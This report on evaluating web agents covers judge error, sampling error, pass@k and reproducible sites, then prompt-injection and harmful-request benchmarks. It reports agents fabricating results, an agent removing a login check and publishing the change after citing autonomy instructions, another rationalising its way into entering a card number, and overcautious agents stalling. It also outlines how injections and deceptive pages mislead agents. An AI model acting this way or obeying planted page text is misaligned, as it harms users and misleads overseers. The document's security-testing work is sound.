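The best temperature differs between models. Microsoft recommends zero for running compressed copies of Fara-7B in two popular desktop programs, but zero hurt MolmoWeb's performance. A repeat should use the same temperature as the original evaluation. Even at zero, the result won't be exactly repeatable, because the websites change and the judge's verdicts can vary. When Xue and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same trajectories at a temperature of zero, the agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points.

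### The judge

The choice of judge can change the score more than any other setting. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues built a more careful judge, WebJudge, for Online-Mind2Web. It lists the task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses them with the record of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It does not use the agent's final answer, because agents sometimes report things that never happened.

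Rosset and colleagues built Microsoft's Universal Verifier. It writes a scoring rubric for the task before processing the attempt, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each rubric item. It scores process and outcome separately, as WebTailBench v1.5 does, and the process score does not penalise the agent for obstacles such as a login wall.

Both teams compared judges with human labels. Xue and colleagues used trajectories from up to six agents. Rosset and colleagues used only trajectories from Fara-7B, 140 on WebTailBench and 106 on Online-Mind2Web. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is for WebTailBench and the second is for Online-Mind2Web.

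| Judge, and the model it runs on | Agreement with people (Xue and colleagues) | Agreement with people (Rosset and colleagues) | Failures it passes | Successes it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 73.9% | 67%, 48% | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 85.7% | 72%, 64% | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | – | 81%, 88% | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

WebJudge looks much worse in the Microsoft tests, perhaps partly because people disagree about what success means. Rosset and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the agent added an unwanted item to the basket or made up part of its answer. They re-examined 30 attempts that annotators for another dataset had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them. Their own reviewers often disagreed too, with a Cohen's kappa on outcomes between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect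 agreement. The Universal Verifier's kappa with these reviewers was 0.58, about the same as their agreement with each other. The Online-Mind2Web figures are the fairer test of the verifier, since its developers refined it on the WebTailBench labels.

A judge's errors change the reported score in a predictable way. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $f$ the share of failures that the judge passes and $g$ the share of successes that it rejects. The reported success rate is then

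$$p(1-g) + (1-p)f.$$

Rosset and colleagues rescored existing runs, so only the judge changed. Fara-7B succeeded on 37.9% of WebVoyager tasks according to the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts. WebVoyager's own judge passed 60% of the runs that the verifier marked as failures and rejected 1% of those it marked as successes. The formula gives $0.379 \times 0.99 + 0.621 \times 0.60$, or about 75%, which is close to the 74.6% that the judge reported.

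A lenient judge raises weak agents' scores the most, because they have more failures that it can wrongly count as successes. WebVoyager's judge gave the GPT-5 agent 90.6% and Fara-7B 74.6%, a gap of 16 points. On the same trajectories, the Universal Verifier gave them 71.0% and 37.9%, a gap of 33 points.

For Fara-7B on WebVoyager, a success rate between 50% and 62% is more believable than 73.5%. The Universal Verifier's figure of 37.9% is too low, because the verifier rejects about a third of real successes. Correcting for its error rates in the table gives between 49% and 55%, although those rates come from other benchmarks. In a separate run with Microsoft's released software, human judges at Browserbase measured 62%.

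Repeating an old test with a newer judge model can make an unchanged agent look worse. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, the share of WebTailBench failures it passed fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. A repeat should use the original judge model and can add a better one alongside it. If the original has been withdrawn, the next best option is to score both the new trajectories and the old ones, if they are available, with the same new judge.

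An open-weight judge avoids that problem, since nobody can withdraw it. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a WebJudge-style evaluator that runs on Qwen3.5-27B. The evaluator agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 trajectories, passed 7 failures and rejected 14 successes, so it understated the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. The paper's "false positive" rate of 4.7% is a share of all 150 trajectories, whereas Rosset and colleagues divide by the failures only, so the two rates are not comparable. Publishing the counts is safer.

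### Runs and sampling error

Fara-7B's scores are averages of three runs, and MolmoWeb's are averages of three to five. On Online-Mind2Web, MolmoWeb-8B scored 35.3% and Fara-7B 34.1%. To see whether that gap means anything, treat the benchmark's $n = 300$ tasks as a random sample of the things people might ask for. The standard error of a success rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.353 \times 0.647}{300}} \approx 0.028,$$

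or 2.8 points. Fara-7B's standard error is almost the same. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which is 3.9 points. The gap of 1.2 points is less than a third of that. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in Fara-7B's favour to 9 points in MolmoWeb's, so these scores are no evidence that either agent is better. To make a gap of 1.2 points stand out at two standard errors, a benchmark would need more than 12,000 tasks.

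More runs average out the agent's luck on each task, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. For comparing the agents on these exact 300 tasks only, three runs each reduce the standard error of the difference to at most 2.2 points, and the 1.2-point gap is still well within that. Fara1.5-9B's 29-point lead over Fara-7B on the same benchmark is more than seven standard errors, so luck with the tasks cannot explain it.

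If both teams publish results for each task, and not just an overall percentage, a repeat can measure the gap between the agents more precisely. Suppose that one agent alone solves 32 of the 300 tasks and the other alone solves 28. The tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the gap, which is 4 tasks, or 1.3 points. Its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{32+28}/300$, or 2.6 points, compared with 3.9 points when only the averages are available.

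### What pass@4 means

MolmoWeb-8B's pass@4 on WebVoyager is 94.7%. To estimate this kind of figure, Gupta and colleagues ran the agent $m = 5$ times on each task and counted the successes, $c$. For each task, they calculated

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

and then averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $m$, are all failures.

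Suppose an agent completes a task in three of five attempts, and $k = 2$. Only one of the ten possible pairs of attempts contains two failures, so the estimate is $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$. A single attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and both attempts succeed in three of the ten pairs. The same five attempts therefore give a success rate of 90%, 60% or 30%, depending on whether the user needs at least one success in two tries, one success in one try, or two successes in a row.

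The estimate is even more generous with $k = 4$. A task that the agent completes once in five attempts counts as 0.8, and one that it completes twice counts as fully solved, because any four of the five attempts must include a success. An agent that failed 60% of the time on every task could therefore have a pass@4 of 100%. The relevant figure for someone who runs MolmoWeb-8B once is 78.2%, and even that depends on a lenient judge.

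The judge's errors also exaggerate pass@4 more than a single-run score. Suppose the agent always fails a task and the judge passes 45% of failures, as WebVoyager's judge did on WebTailBench. If its errors were independent, the judge would pass at least one of four failed attempts 91% of the time. Errors on the same task probably aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller.

Comparing pass@4 with the single-run score shows whether failures are random. On Online-Mind2Web, MolmoWeb-8B's single-run score is 35.3%. If every task had that same chance of success, pass@4 would be 82%. The reported pass@4 is 60.5%, so the failures are concentrated in certain tasks, and retrying those tasks will often not help.

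### Figures that disagree between papers

The two published Online-Mind2Web success rates for OpenAI's computer-use model, 42.9% and 58.3%, are for different systems. Awadallah and colleagues measured 42.9% in late 2025 by running computer-use-preview, a model that OpenAI offered to developers. The 58.3% is for Operator, OpenAI's finished product, which Xue and colleagues had tested by April 2025. Gupta and colleagues listed the 58.3% from the benchmark's leaderboard under computer-use-preview, beside scores that Microsoft had measured for that model. In the later Fara1.5 article, Awadallah and colleagues list the 58.3% under Operator.

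The two systems' scores also differ widely on WebVoyager, at 87.0% for Operator and 70.9% for computer-use-preview. OpenAI's own harness, a different version of the model or the later test date could each explain part of the gap. Operator's 58.3% also depends on the judge, which was WebJudge running on o4-mini. For the same trajectories, human judges gave a success rate of 61.3%, and WebJudge running on GPT-4o gave 71.8%.

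Fara-7B scored 38.4% on the original version of WebTailBench and 24.1% for outcome on version 1.5. A change of judge is enough to explain nearly all of this drop. Rosset and colleagues rescored Fara-7B's runs on the original tasks and got 39.6% with the benchmark's first judge but 23.2% with the Universal Verifier's outcome verdict. The change of judge doesn't explain why the process score rose from 39.6% on the rescored runs to 48.8% on version 1.5. The tasks, the rubrics or the verifier must have changed as well, or the agent had better luck with the websites.

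Anyone who follows Microsoft's current instructions should expect the lower figure. Its WebTailBench script scores outcomes by default, and according to a comment in the instructions, the repository's Fara-7B numbers use the same measure. But those numbers include the 38.4%, which fits the original judge, not the outcome verdict.

Gupta and colleagues could not tell which judge Microsoft had used for WebTailBench, so they used WebVoyager's. They reported 49.5% for MolmoWeb-8B, apparently 11 points ahead of Fara-7B. The Fara-7B paper names the judge model, o4-mini, but Microsoft did not release an official verifier until April 2026, after MolmoWeb's release.

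The error rates in the judge table show that the change of judge could account for MolmoWeb's whole lead. Correcting the Universal Verifier's 23.2% for the successes it rejects gives Fara-7B an estimated true success rate of about 33% on WebTailBench. With WebVoyager's judge, which accepts 76% of successes and 45% of failures, the measured rate would then be $0.33 \times 0.76 + 0.67 \times 0.45$, or about 55%. This is a rough estimate from 140 labelled trajectories, and it doesn't show that Fara-7B is the better agent.

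### Test sites that stay the same

Some of these problems disappear if the evaluator controls the websites. The price is realism, and a fixed test can still go wrong.

WebArena's self-hosted sites can be reset before each run, and code can check the result. Even so, two later papers could not run all 812 of its tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789, because the Wikipedia copy needed for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded. *WAREX* (2025) covers 660 and leaves out the map site, which the evaluators could not set up properly.

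Checks in code can also be consistently wrong. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures for a set of WebArena trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where human judges found a success rate of 55.1% and the benchmark's original rules gave 30.8%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also warns that rules for web tasks often reject successful attempts. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a corrected release, WebArena-Verified, which has audited tasks and reference answers, new scoring code and numbered versions of the data. WebArena-Verified is a better choice than the original for any new test, but it still covers only a handful of sites that never change. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that WebArena scores can mislead developers who want to know how an agent will do on real tasks.

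Recreated websites offer more variety. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) used a coding agent to turn screenshots of 149 real sites into working copies, each with its own database. A copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. Agents can send messages or place orders on these copies without affecting anyone, and a program can inspect the database afterwards.

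In a small human check of the copies, 90% of the functions worked, but only 81% of the search functions did. Reviewers could carry out 90% of the tasks, and the automatic check was right in 76% of cases. Most of its errors arose because resetting the database filled it with different random data. Rerunning the checking program after a reset can correct this. Microsoft's recreated sites, described earlier, suggest that skills learned on copies carry over to the originals, but a score on a copy doesn't measure how an agent handles the original site's bot defences, pop-ups or redesigns.

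*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measures how website redesigns affect an agent's success rate. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs based on different periods of the web. The 231 goals and the underlying data stay the same across designs, and code checks the answers. People succeeded on 97.1% of tasks in every version. Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across designs when it read screenshots with numbered elements, but only from 20.4% to 27.8% when it read the page's HTML.

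Training on one design also made a text-based agent less able to handle others. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on the oldest version scored 23.0% there and 9.7% on the fifth version, which imitates today's web. The designs span decades, so they differ more than a live site is likely to change in a year. The general models in the study also did poorly with plain screenshots (Qwen-3 VL 8B scored under 1%), so the results are weak evidence of how specialised screenshot agents such as Fara would cope.

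With saved traces from the original test, a second team can score the runs with another judge, check individual verdicts and look for blocked pages. It cannot test a new agent on them, because they contain only the pages that the first agent visited. In their reproducibility statement for HyperBrowseComp, Aji and colleagues accept that an exact rerun can give a different result as pages, search rankings and tools change, and they preserve outputs and traces so that others can audit the reported result. They also promise to release the benchmark's full data and code. The benchmark's short factual answers also help keep scores consistent between judges, and changing the judge moved total scores by at most 0.8 points.

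For most teams, the practical solution is to combine methods. A self-hosted or recreated site can show whether a change to the model or harness broke something, because the pages stay the same. A live run shows how the agent performs on the current web. To compare two agents on live sites, the evaluator should run both in the same week, preferably alternating between them task by task, so that a redesign or outage affects both.

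### What to report

A reader needs the following details to repeat a live-site score or to understand why a repeat gave a different result. For attack results, the reader also needs details of the attacks.

- **Model:** the exact version of the weights, any compression, and the versions of the serving software and harness. For a closed model, give the full name and the dates of use.
- **Tasks:** the task file that the evaluators ran, with every removed, reworded or re-dated task marked. Include the starting page and whether the agent could use web search.
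- **Browser:** the host, its location and the dates of each run.
- **Limits:** the maximum number of steps and how many old screenshots the model received.
- **Retries:** what counted as a browser error, how many retries were allowed, how many tasks never finished and how the score treats them.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, top-p and any other setting that affects the model's output.
- **Judge:** its model version and prompt, and whether it scored process or outcome. Give the number of failures it passed and successes it rejected on a human-labelled sample of this agent's own trajectories.
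- **Runs:** the score of each run as well as the average, with a standard error.
- **Pass@k:** the number of attempts per task and how the best one was chosen, always next to the single-run score.
- **Comparisons:** which scores the evaluators measured themselves and which they copied, with the source and the exact system for each.
- **Task results:** a success or failure for every task and run, and the trajectories where privacy allows.

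## Designing a security test that does not mistake inability for safety

Nobody can trick an agent into submitting a form that it doesn't know how to fill in. A security test that counts every failed attack as a defence therefore makes less capable agents look safer than they are, and a developer who fixes an agent's clicking may see its security score fall.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores how much of the harmful task an agent completes. When people use it to rank models, a botched attempt therefore counts as safe, just as a refusal does. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, and the safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The same model had the second-lowest score on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow injected instructions. A developer can't tell from the AgentHarm score whether Llama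 failed at the harmful tasks or refused them, and the InjecAgent result doesn't prove that it failed, because the two benchmarks measure different things.

Agents often attempt an attacker's task and fail to finish it. For *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) put prompt injections on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Depending on the model, agents started on the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of cases and finished it in 0% to 17%. The team calls this "security by incompetence" in the published abstract.

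### Pairing each attack with a harmless task

Wu and colleagues at Fudan University published the WebTrap Farm test framework in November 2026 with their survey of harnesses. The framework pairs every attack task with a usability task, which requires the same interaction but contains no attack. If the attack page is designed to induce a download, the malicious content is removed in the usability version and the agent is openly asked to download the file. If the attack is a request to post a biased statement on a forum, the usability task is to post a positive statement on the same page.

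Each pair has one of three outcomes:

- **Attack success:** the agent completes the unsafe action.
- **Defence success:** it doesn't complete the unsafe action, but it completes the usability task.
- **Capability failure:** it completes neither.

Let $A$, $D$ and $C$ be the numbers of each. The attack success rate (ASR), defence success rate (DSR) and task completion rate (TCR) are then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{A}{A+D}, \qquad \text{DSR} = \frac{D}{A+D}, \qquad \text{TCR} = \frac{A+D}{A+D+C}.$$

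The first two add up to 100%. The third, despite its name, is the share of tasks on which the agent showed it could operate the page, either by falling for the attack or by passing the usability task.

A hypothetical agent faces 100 attack tasks. It carries out 20 of the attacks, resists 50 and fails both versions of the other 30. The raw attack success rate is 20%. The corrected rate leaves out the 30 capability failures, so it is 20/70, or 28.6%. The defence success rate is 50/70, or 71.4%, and the task completion rate is 70%.

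The correction can be larger in practice. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 142 injection tasks and counted a capability failure whenever the agent never reached the malicious content. MAI-UI-8B, a small specialised agent, fell for 36 attacks and never reached 53, so excluding those 53 raises its attack success rate from 25.4% to 40.4%. Gemini 3 Pro never reached only 12, and the same correction raises its rate from 61.3% to 66.9%. Inability therefore accounts for about a quarter of the apparent gap between the two agents.

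The corrected rate assumes that the invented agent would fall for the 30 missing attacks as often as for the other 70. Nobody has observed this, and the missing tasks are probably harder. It is safer to also report bounds, which are 20% if the agent would have resisted all 30 attacks and 50% if it would have fallen for all of them. Wang and colleagues calculate such bounds for InjecAgent because only 38.7% of one model's outputs were valid.

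### What paired tasks can miss

WebTrap Farm counts a successful attack even when the agent fails the usability task. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task only if the agent passes its harmless version in all four runs. Suppose that 10 of the invented agent's 20 successful attacks were on tasks whose harmless version it failed. Excluding those 10 would lower the rate calculated from the same runs from 20/70 (28.6%) to 10/60 (16.7%).

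Feng and colleagues also count a task as compromised if any of its four attack runs causes harm. As with pass@4, the result isn't comparable with a single-run rate, because an agent that causes harm in 20% of runs on every task would score 59%.

An overcautious agent may refuse the harmless task too, and then it looks incapable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs can't distinguish overcaution from inability. Someone has to read a sample of the failed usability runs to tell which caused the failures.

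An agent can also avoid harm by giving up. WebTrap Farm's defence rate doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes the user's task while under attack, so an agent that abandoned every suspicious page would score perfectly. Chen and colleagues record such runs separately as "stalled". When they added a safety instruction to Qwen3.5-397B, attack success fell from 51.6% to 37.0%, but stalled runs rose from 2 to 20 and the share of tasks it completed safely barely changed (46.8% to 47.2%). A test should therefore report how often the agent still completes the user's task.

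Other teams separate inability from defence without writing a second set of tasks:

- Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, start the agent on the page that contains the injection, so it can't fail by getting lost. They also count attempts separately from successes. One agent attempted 92.5% of attacks, while no agent in that setting completed more than 66.2%.
- *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adds an attack goal that needs only a click on a link, because an agent may ignore an injection simply because following it is too much work.
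- *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) divides failed attacks into refusals, timeouts, blocked interfaces and invalid actions, with people checking the cases.

Starting the agent at the injection probably takes the least work of these, though the agent can still fail after that point. Attempt counts are a useful warning of what a more capable model might do. Liao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 83% of attacks even when it had to navigate to the injection itself.

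### What WebTrap Farm tested and found

Wu and colleagues ran seven models in six configurations of four open-source harnesses: SeeAct, Agent-E, Browser Use with text, Browser Use with screenshots, Skyvern 1.0, and Skyvern 2.0. They tested each of the 42 combinations on 505 attack tasks, for a total of more than 21,000 attack runs.

The tasks are of three types:

- **Harmful requests (160 tasks):** the user asks for something harmful, such as misinformation or help with cybercrime. There are five kinds of harm, with eight requests for each and four ways of phrasing every request.
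- **Prompt injection (158 tasks):** the malicious text is in a form, a screen-reader label, a link or a long passage. Some of it is invisible to a person.
- **Deceptive design (187 tasks):** the page uses pop-ups, advertisements, extra form fields or preselected options to mislead the agent.

The attacks on web pages are designed to make the agent enter sensitive information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access.

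A script on each test page records clicks, submitted text, downloads and permission requests, so evaluators can score any agent, including a closed commercial one, without its internal logs. Harmful requests often produce free text, so GPT-4o judged the responses to them. Its judgments matched the human consensus on 99.55% of a sample of 672 outputs.

Across all open-source combinations, the attack success rate was 32.55%. Two commercial agents had lower rates, 16.85% for Claude Computer Use and 15.14% for Gemini Computer Use. The table gives each model's attack success rate, averaged over the six harness configurations. The two Qwen models have open weights.

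| Model | Overall | Harmful requests | Prompt injection | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.90% | 3.25% | 36.03% | 22.55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.38% | 10.81% | 37.59% | 29.47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.41% | 5.52% | 36.48% | 33.97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.11% | 31.03% | 31.19% | 33.72% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.34% | 44.73% | 29.48% | 38.99% |
| GPT-4o | 39.12% | 32.15% | 35.86% | 46.57% |
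| Qwen3-VL-30B | 41.73% | 57.94% | 27.78% | 42.25% |
| All models | 32.55% | 27.34% | 33.54% | 35.27% |

Claude Opus 4.5 almost never carried out a harmful request but followed more than a third of the injections. Qwen3-VL-30B was the worst model on harmful requests and the best on injections. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently does little to protect it against injections, and an overall score hides the difference between its results on the two.

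Qwen's low injection figure may partly reflect another kind of inability, which is failing to notice the injection. Wu and colleagues count it as a successful defence when an agent never notices the injection and carries on with its task. The usability task openly asks for the unsafe page's action, so passing it shows that the agent can press the download button, but not that it would have spotted an instruction buried in the page. A successor to Qwen3-VL-30B that notices more injections could therefore be easier to attack.

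### Unsafe actions without any attack text

Some of the injection and deceptive-design pages contained no injected instruction or persuasive message but still gave the agent a chance to do something unsafe, such as filling in a credit-card field on a course-selection form. Wu and colleagues call these "naive" attacks and included them as a baseline.

The baseline was sometimes as high as the attack rate. SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50.00% of the naive injection pages and 49.37% of the pages with injected text. On deceptive pages, Browser Use with text did so in 41.27% of naive cases and 36.30% of the others.

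Wu and colleagues conclude from the logs that the agents treat whatever is on the page as part of the task. If a form has a card field, the agent fills it in, and nothing in the harness checks whether the user's task needs a card number. Explicit attack text can even make an attack less likely to succeed, because phrases common in attacks sometimes trigger the model's safety training.

SeeAct's 49.44% attack success rate for injection therefore mostly reflects careless form-filling that would have happened without an attacker's text, and a filter for injected instructions would barely reduce it. A prompt-injection test needs both the usability task, to check whether the agent can do the unsafe thing, and the naive page, to check whether it does so without injected instructions.

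### How much the harness changes

The next table shows defence success rates for four of the models in each harness, and the overall rate for all seven.

| Harness | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-30B | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 57.45% | 68.95% | 56.58% | 41.16% | 57.69% |
| Browser Use (text) | 60.90% | 73.17% | 60.84% | 60.35% | 66.16% |
| Browser Use (screenshots) | 64.46% | 74.89% | 58.81% | 59.78% | 65.92% |
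| Agent-E | 83.79% | 75.19% | 82.16% | 76.13% | 79.76% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 61.94% | 91.55% | 74.88% | 69.19% | 78.20% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 42.89% | 77.59% | 50.72% | 45.12% | 58.01% |

With GPT-4o, defence success ranges from 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0 to 83.79% in Agent-E. The best harness also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest defence success rate of the seven models in four of the harnesses but the lowest in Agent-E, where both Qwen models beat it. Someone who can't afford a stronger model may therefore gain as much security by switching harnesses.

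Wu and colleagues checked these differences with a logistic regression. For harness $h$, model $m$ and task $t$ of attack type $c$, it estimates the probability $p$ of a security outcome as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_h + \beta_m + \gamma_{hm} + \delta_c + u_t.$$

The term $\gamma_{hm}$ is the extra effect of pairing a particular harness with a particular model, and $u_t$ allows for some tasks being harder to defend than others. The $p$-values for the harness, the model and the pairing were all below $10^{-45}$. The effects remained significant when the team relabelled the capability failures in the most extreme ways. The $p$-values are so small partly because there were thousands of runs, so the table is a better guide to the size of the effects.

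Harnesses differ in ability too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. Among web agents, Skyvern 2.0 completes 85.25% of tasks and Agent-E only 61.33%. Without the correction for capability failures, their attack success rates would be about 36% and 12%, which would make Agent-E look three times as safe. The corrected rates are 42% and 20%, so Agent-E is still safer, but by a factor of about two.

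Other studies found similar effects on safety. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model followed none of the malicious requests as a chatbot but 46.6% of them inside a web-agent harness. The paper attributes this partly to the harness putting the user's request into the system prompt, where models normally receive trusted instructions. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a Qwen model was the most compliant of four models with banking rules when a reviewer checked its work, but the least compliant when it had to search for the policy. The exact ranking is uncertain because the study had only 156 cases per combination and the models' confidence intervals overlap.

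The clearest example comes from coding agents. Feng and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks in a minimal harness and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex, although it passed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in both. They suggest that instructions to keep going can override a model's caution. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that removing a login check would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously and published the change. It stopped in another run with the same set-up.

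### Which stages stopped attacks, and which changes helped

Wu and colleagues used the agents' logs to find at which of the harness's four stages each successful defence took effect. They scored each stage by the share it stopped of the attacks that had passed all earlier stages. If goal interpretation stops 80 of 100 attacks and planning stops 10 of the remaining 20, planning scores 50%.

Agent-E's goal interpreter stopped 82.71% of harmful requests. Skyvern 2.0's interpreter stopped only 8.13%, so having an interpreter isn't enough. Agent-E's page reader stopped 78.99% of attacks placed in web pages by extracting only the text and elements relevant to the task, while the other harnesses' page readers each stopped less than 20%. Skyvern 1.0 relied on planning, which stopped 78.17% of the web attacks that reached it.

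The last stage, carrying out the action, stopped almost nothing on the web side, because by then the attack is an ordinary click or form entry that doesn't look suspicious. These stage figures are approximate. For Browser Use with text, they imply that about 35% of harmful requests got through, compared with 25.87% in the main results.

To test what caused the differences, the team changed one part of a harness at a time and reran 100 tasks with GPT-4o. Each percentage is the share of attacks that the altered stage stopped.

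| Change | Attack type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Agent-E's goal interpreter Skyvern 2.0's less detailed prompt | Harmful requests | 75.61% | 53.85% |
| Remove risk warnings from Browser Use's planning prompt (screenshots) | Harmful requests | 73.91% | 43.48% |
| Remove risk warnings from Agent-E's planning prompt | Harmful requests | 92.86% | 69.77% |
| Let Agent-E's model receive every page element | Web pages | 56.94% | 50.70% |
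| Remove the reminder of the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0's planning prompt | Web pages | 70.73% | 54.05% |
| Give Agent-E's planner the user's original request | Web pages | 19.35% | 43.59% |

The last change is the most useful for developers because it adds protection with only a few lines of text. Agent-E's planner had been working from another model's summary, which sometimes turned a malicious instruction on the page into a step of the plan. Once it had the original request, the planner could check whether that step belonged in the plan.

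The evidence for page filtering is weaker. The measured fall was 6 points, but the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points even if all 100 tasks counted. Filters can also remove too much. In *WebTrap* (2026), which is unrelated to WebTrap Farm, two versions of a filter reduced attack success in a file browser to 0%, but they also reduced completion of the user's tasks to 0% because they deleted content the agent needed.

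Prompts are a fragile defence, and an agent's inability to do a task properly can make it less safe. In one run, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that asked for a credit-card number at the end. Its goal included a rule against giving out sensitive information, and at first it refused to fill in the field. It then submitted the form but failed to detect that the submission had worked, so it kept trying. Over several attempts it went from calling the field unsafe to calling it irrelevant and then necessary, and it entered the number.

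### How far the results apply

The study included none of the specialised open-weight agents described earlier, such as Fara1.5 or MolmoWeb. The newest models in the open-source harnesses, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. The figures therefore can't rank the agents someone would choose today. The finding that harnesses matter is more likely to last, because it holds across seven models and Feng and colleagues found the same with newer ones.

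The attacks are fixed, and each method had already appeared in at least two earlier studies. A real attacker would adapt to the agent, so the measured rates are closer to a minimum than to a forecast. The paper's reviewers raised the same concern and pointed out that only four of the design conclusions are based on controlled experiments: those about detailed goal interpretation, risk warnings, page filtering and reminders of the user's goal. The comparisons of text with screenshots, and of one planner with several, come from harnesses that also differ in many other ways.

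All the pages were self-hosted, which protects real users but may change how the agents behave. Chiang and colleagues suspect that agents take more risks when they recognise a mock-up. Feng and colleagues warn that the bias can be in either direction, since an agent that detects a safety test may become overcautious.

Most combinations had one completed run per task, at a temperature of zero. Wu and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark three times with two of the models, and the rates had an average standard deviation of 1.73 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) rightly proposes checking whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same one does. The 41-point gap between Agent-E and Skyvern 2.0 with GPT-4o easily passes this test, but the 0.24-point gap between Browser Use's text and screenshot versions does not.

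## Testing whether an agent refuses harmful requests

Developers usually report an agent's resistance to misuse as a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests the agent turned down. The rate depends heavily on which requests the testers chose and whether the developer had trained the model on similar ones.

### What a web agent adds to existing abuse

Spammers and fraudsters already use scripts and hired workers. A script is fast, but someone has to write it for a particular site and repair it when the site changes. A worker can use any site but needs wages and a few minutes for each job. A web agent can use sites that nobody has programmed it for, and one person can run many copies.

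| Misuse | What scripts and people already do | What a web agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Scripts send bulk email at almost no cost | Messages sent through contact forms and forums, with wording that fits each page |
| Fake accounts and reviews | Scripts fill in one site's sign-up form; people write the convincing reviews | One tool for many different forms, with new text each time |
| Harassment | A person searches for the target and posts, but has limited time | Collecting details about someone from several sites, and posting again and again |
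| Fraud | People write false listings and reply to victims | Posting the listing and handling the replies with little human work |
| Mass scraping | Scripts copy simple pages very quickly | Reaching information that appears only after several clicks or form entries |

This comparison is based on what the tools can do, not on measurements of how criminals use them. Agents help most with work that varies from site to site. For bulk email or simple scraping, an agent that processes over 100,000 tokens per task is a poor substitute for a script.

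Agents can cost more than people. At 2025 prices, and counting failed attempts, Fara-7B costs about 3 cents per completed WebVoyager task and 18 cents per completed WebTailBench task. A worker paid 3 dollars an hour who needs three minutes per task costs 15 cents. For the harder tasks, the attraction of an agent would be scale and not having to recruit anyone. Better agents and lower prices will make agents cheaper relative to people.

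### How the benchmarks work

*AgentHarm* (2024) tests a model with 104 simulated tools, such as a search engine, instead of a browser. It has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and another 330 tasks that are variations on these. According to *When Refusals Fail* (2025), the variations can add a hint about which tool to use first, detailed instructions, or both. *AgentHarm* withheld 30% of the tasks to keep them out of training data.

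AgentHarm reports both a completion score, called the harm score, and a refusal rate. A language model decides whether the agent refused, and a failed attempt doesn't count as a refusal. Many models comply without a jailbreak (a prompt that works around safety training). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a harm score of 82.2% for Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model, when testers used no jailbreak.

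BrowserART tests refusals in a browser, using 100 harmful behaviours and 40 synthetic websites. In 47 of the behaviours the agent produces harmful content, such as a malicious email, and in the other 53 it does something harmful on a page, such as manipulating a form. Many of the requests come from chat benchmarks and are reworded only enough to make them browser tasks, so testers can compare a model's behaviour in chat and in a browser. According to the survey, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. It complied with 100% when the testers combined several known attacks.

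A model's refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in a browser. Coding agents have a similar problem. The survey cites a study in which putting a model into a coding agent made attacks succeed 1.6 times as often on average.

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade et al., 2025) has 250 harmful tasks set in copies of a forum, a shop, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. There are 50 for each of five kinds of harm: misinformation, harassment, illegal activity, cybercrime and social bias. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart that needs the same skills. For example, one harmful task is to blackmail the shop's owner through the contact form, and its counterpart is to send a thank-you note through the same form.

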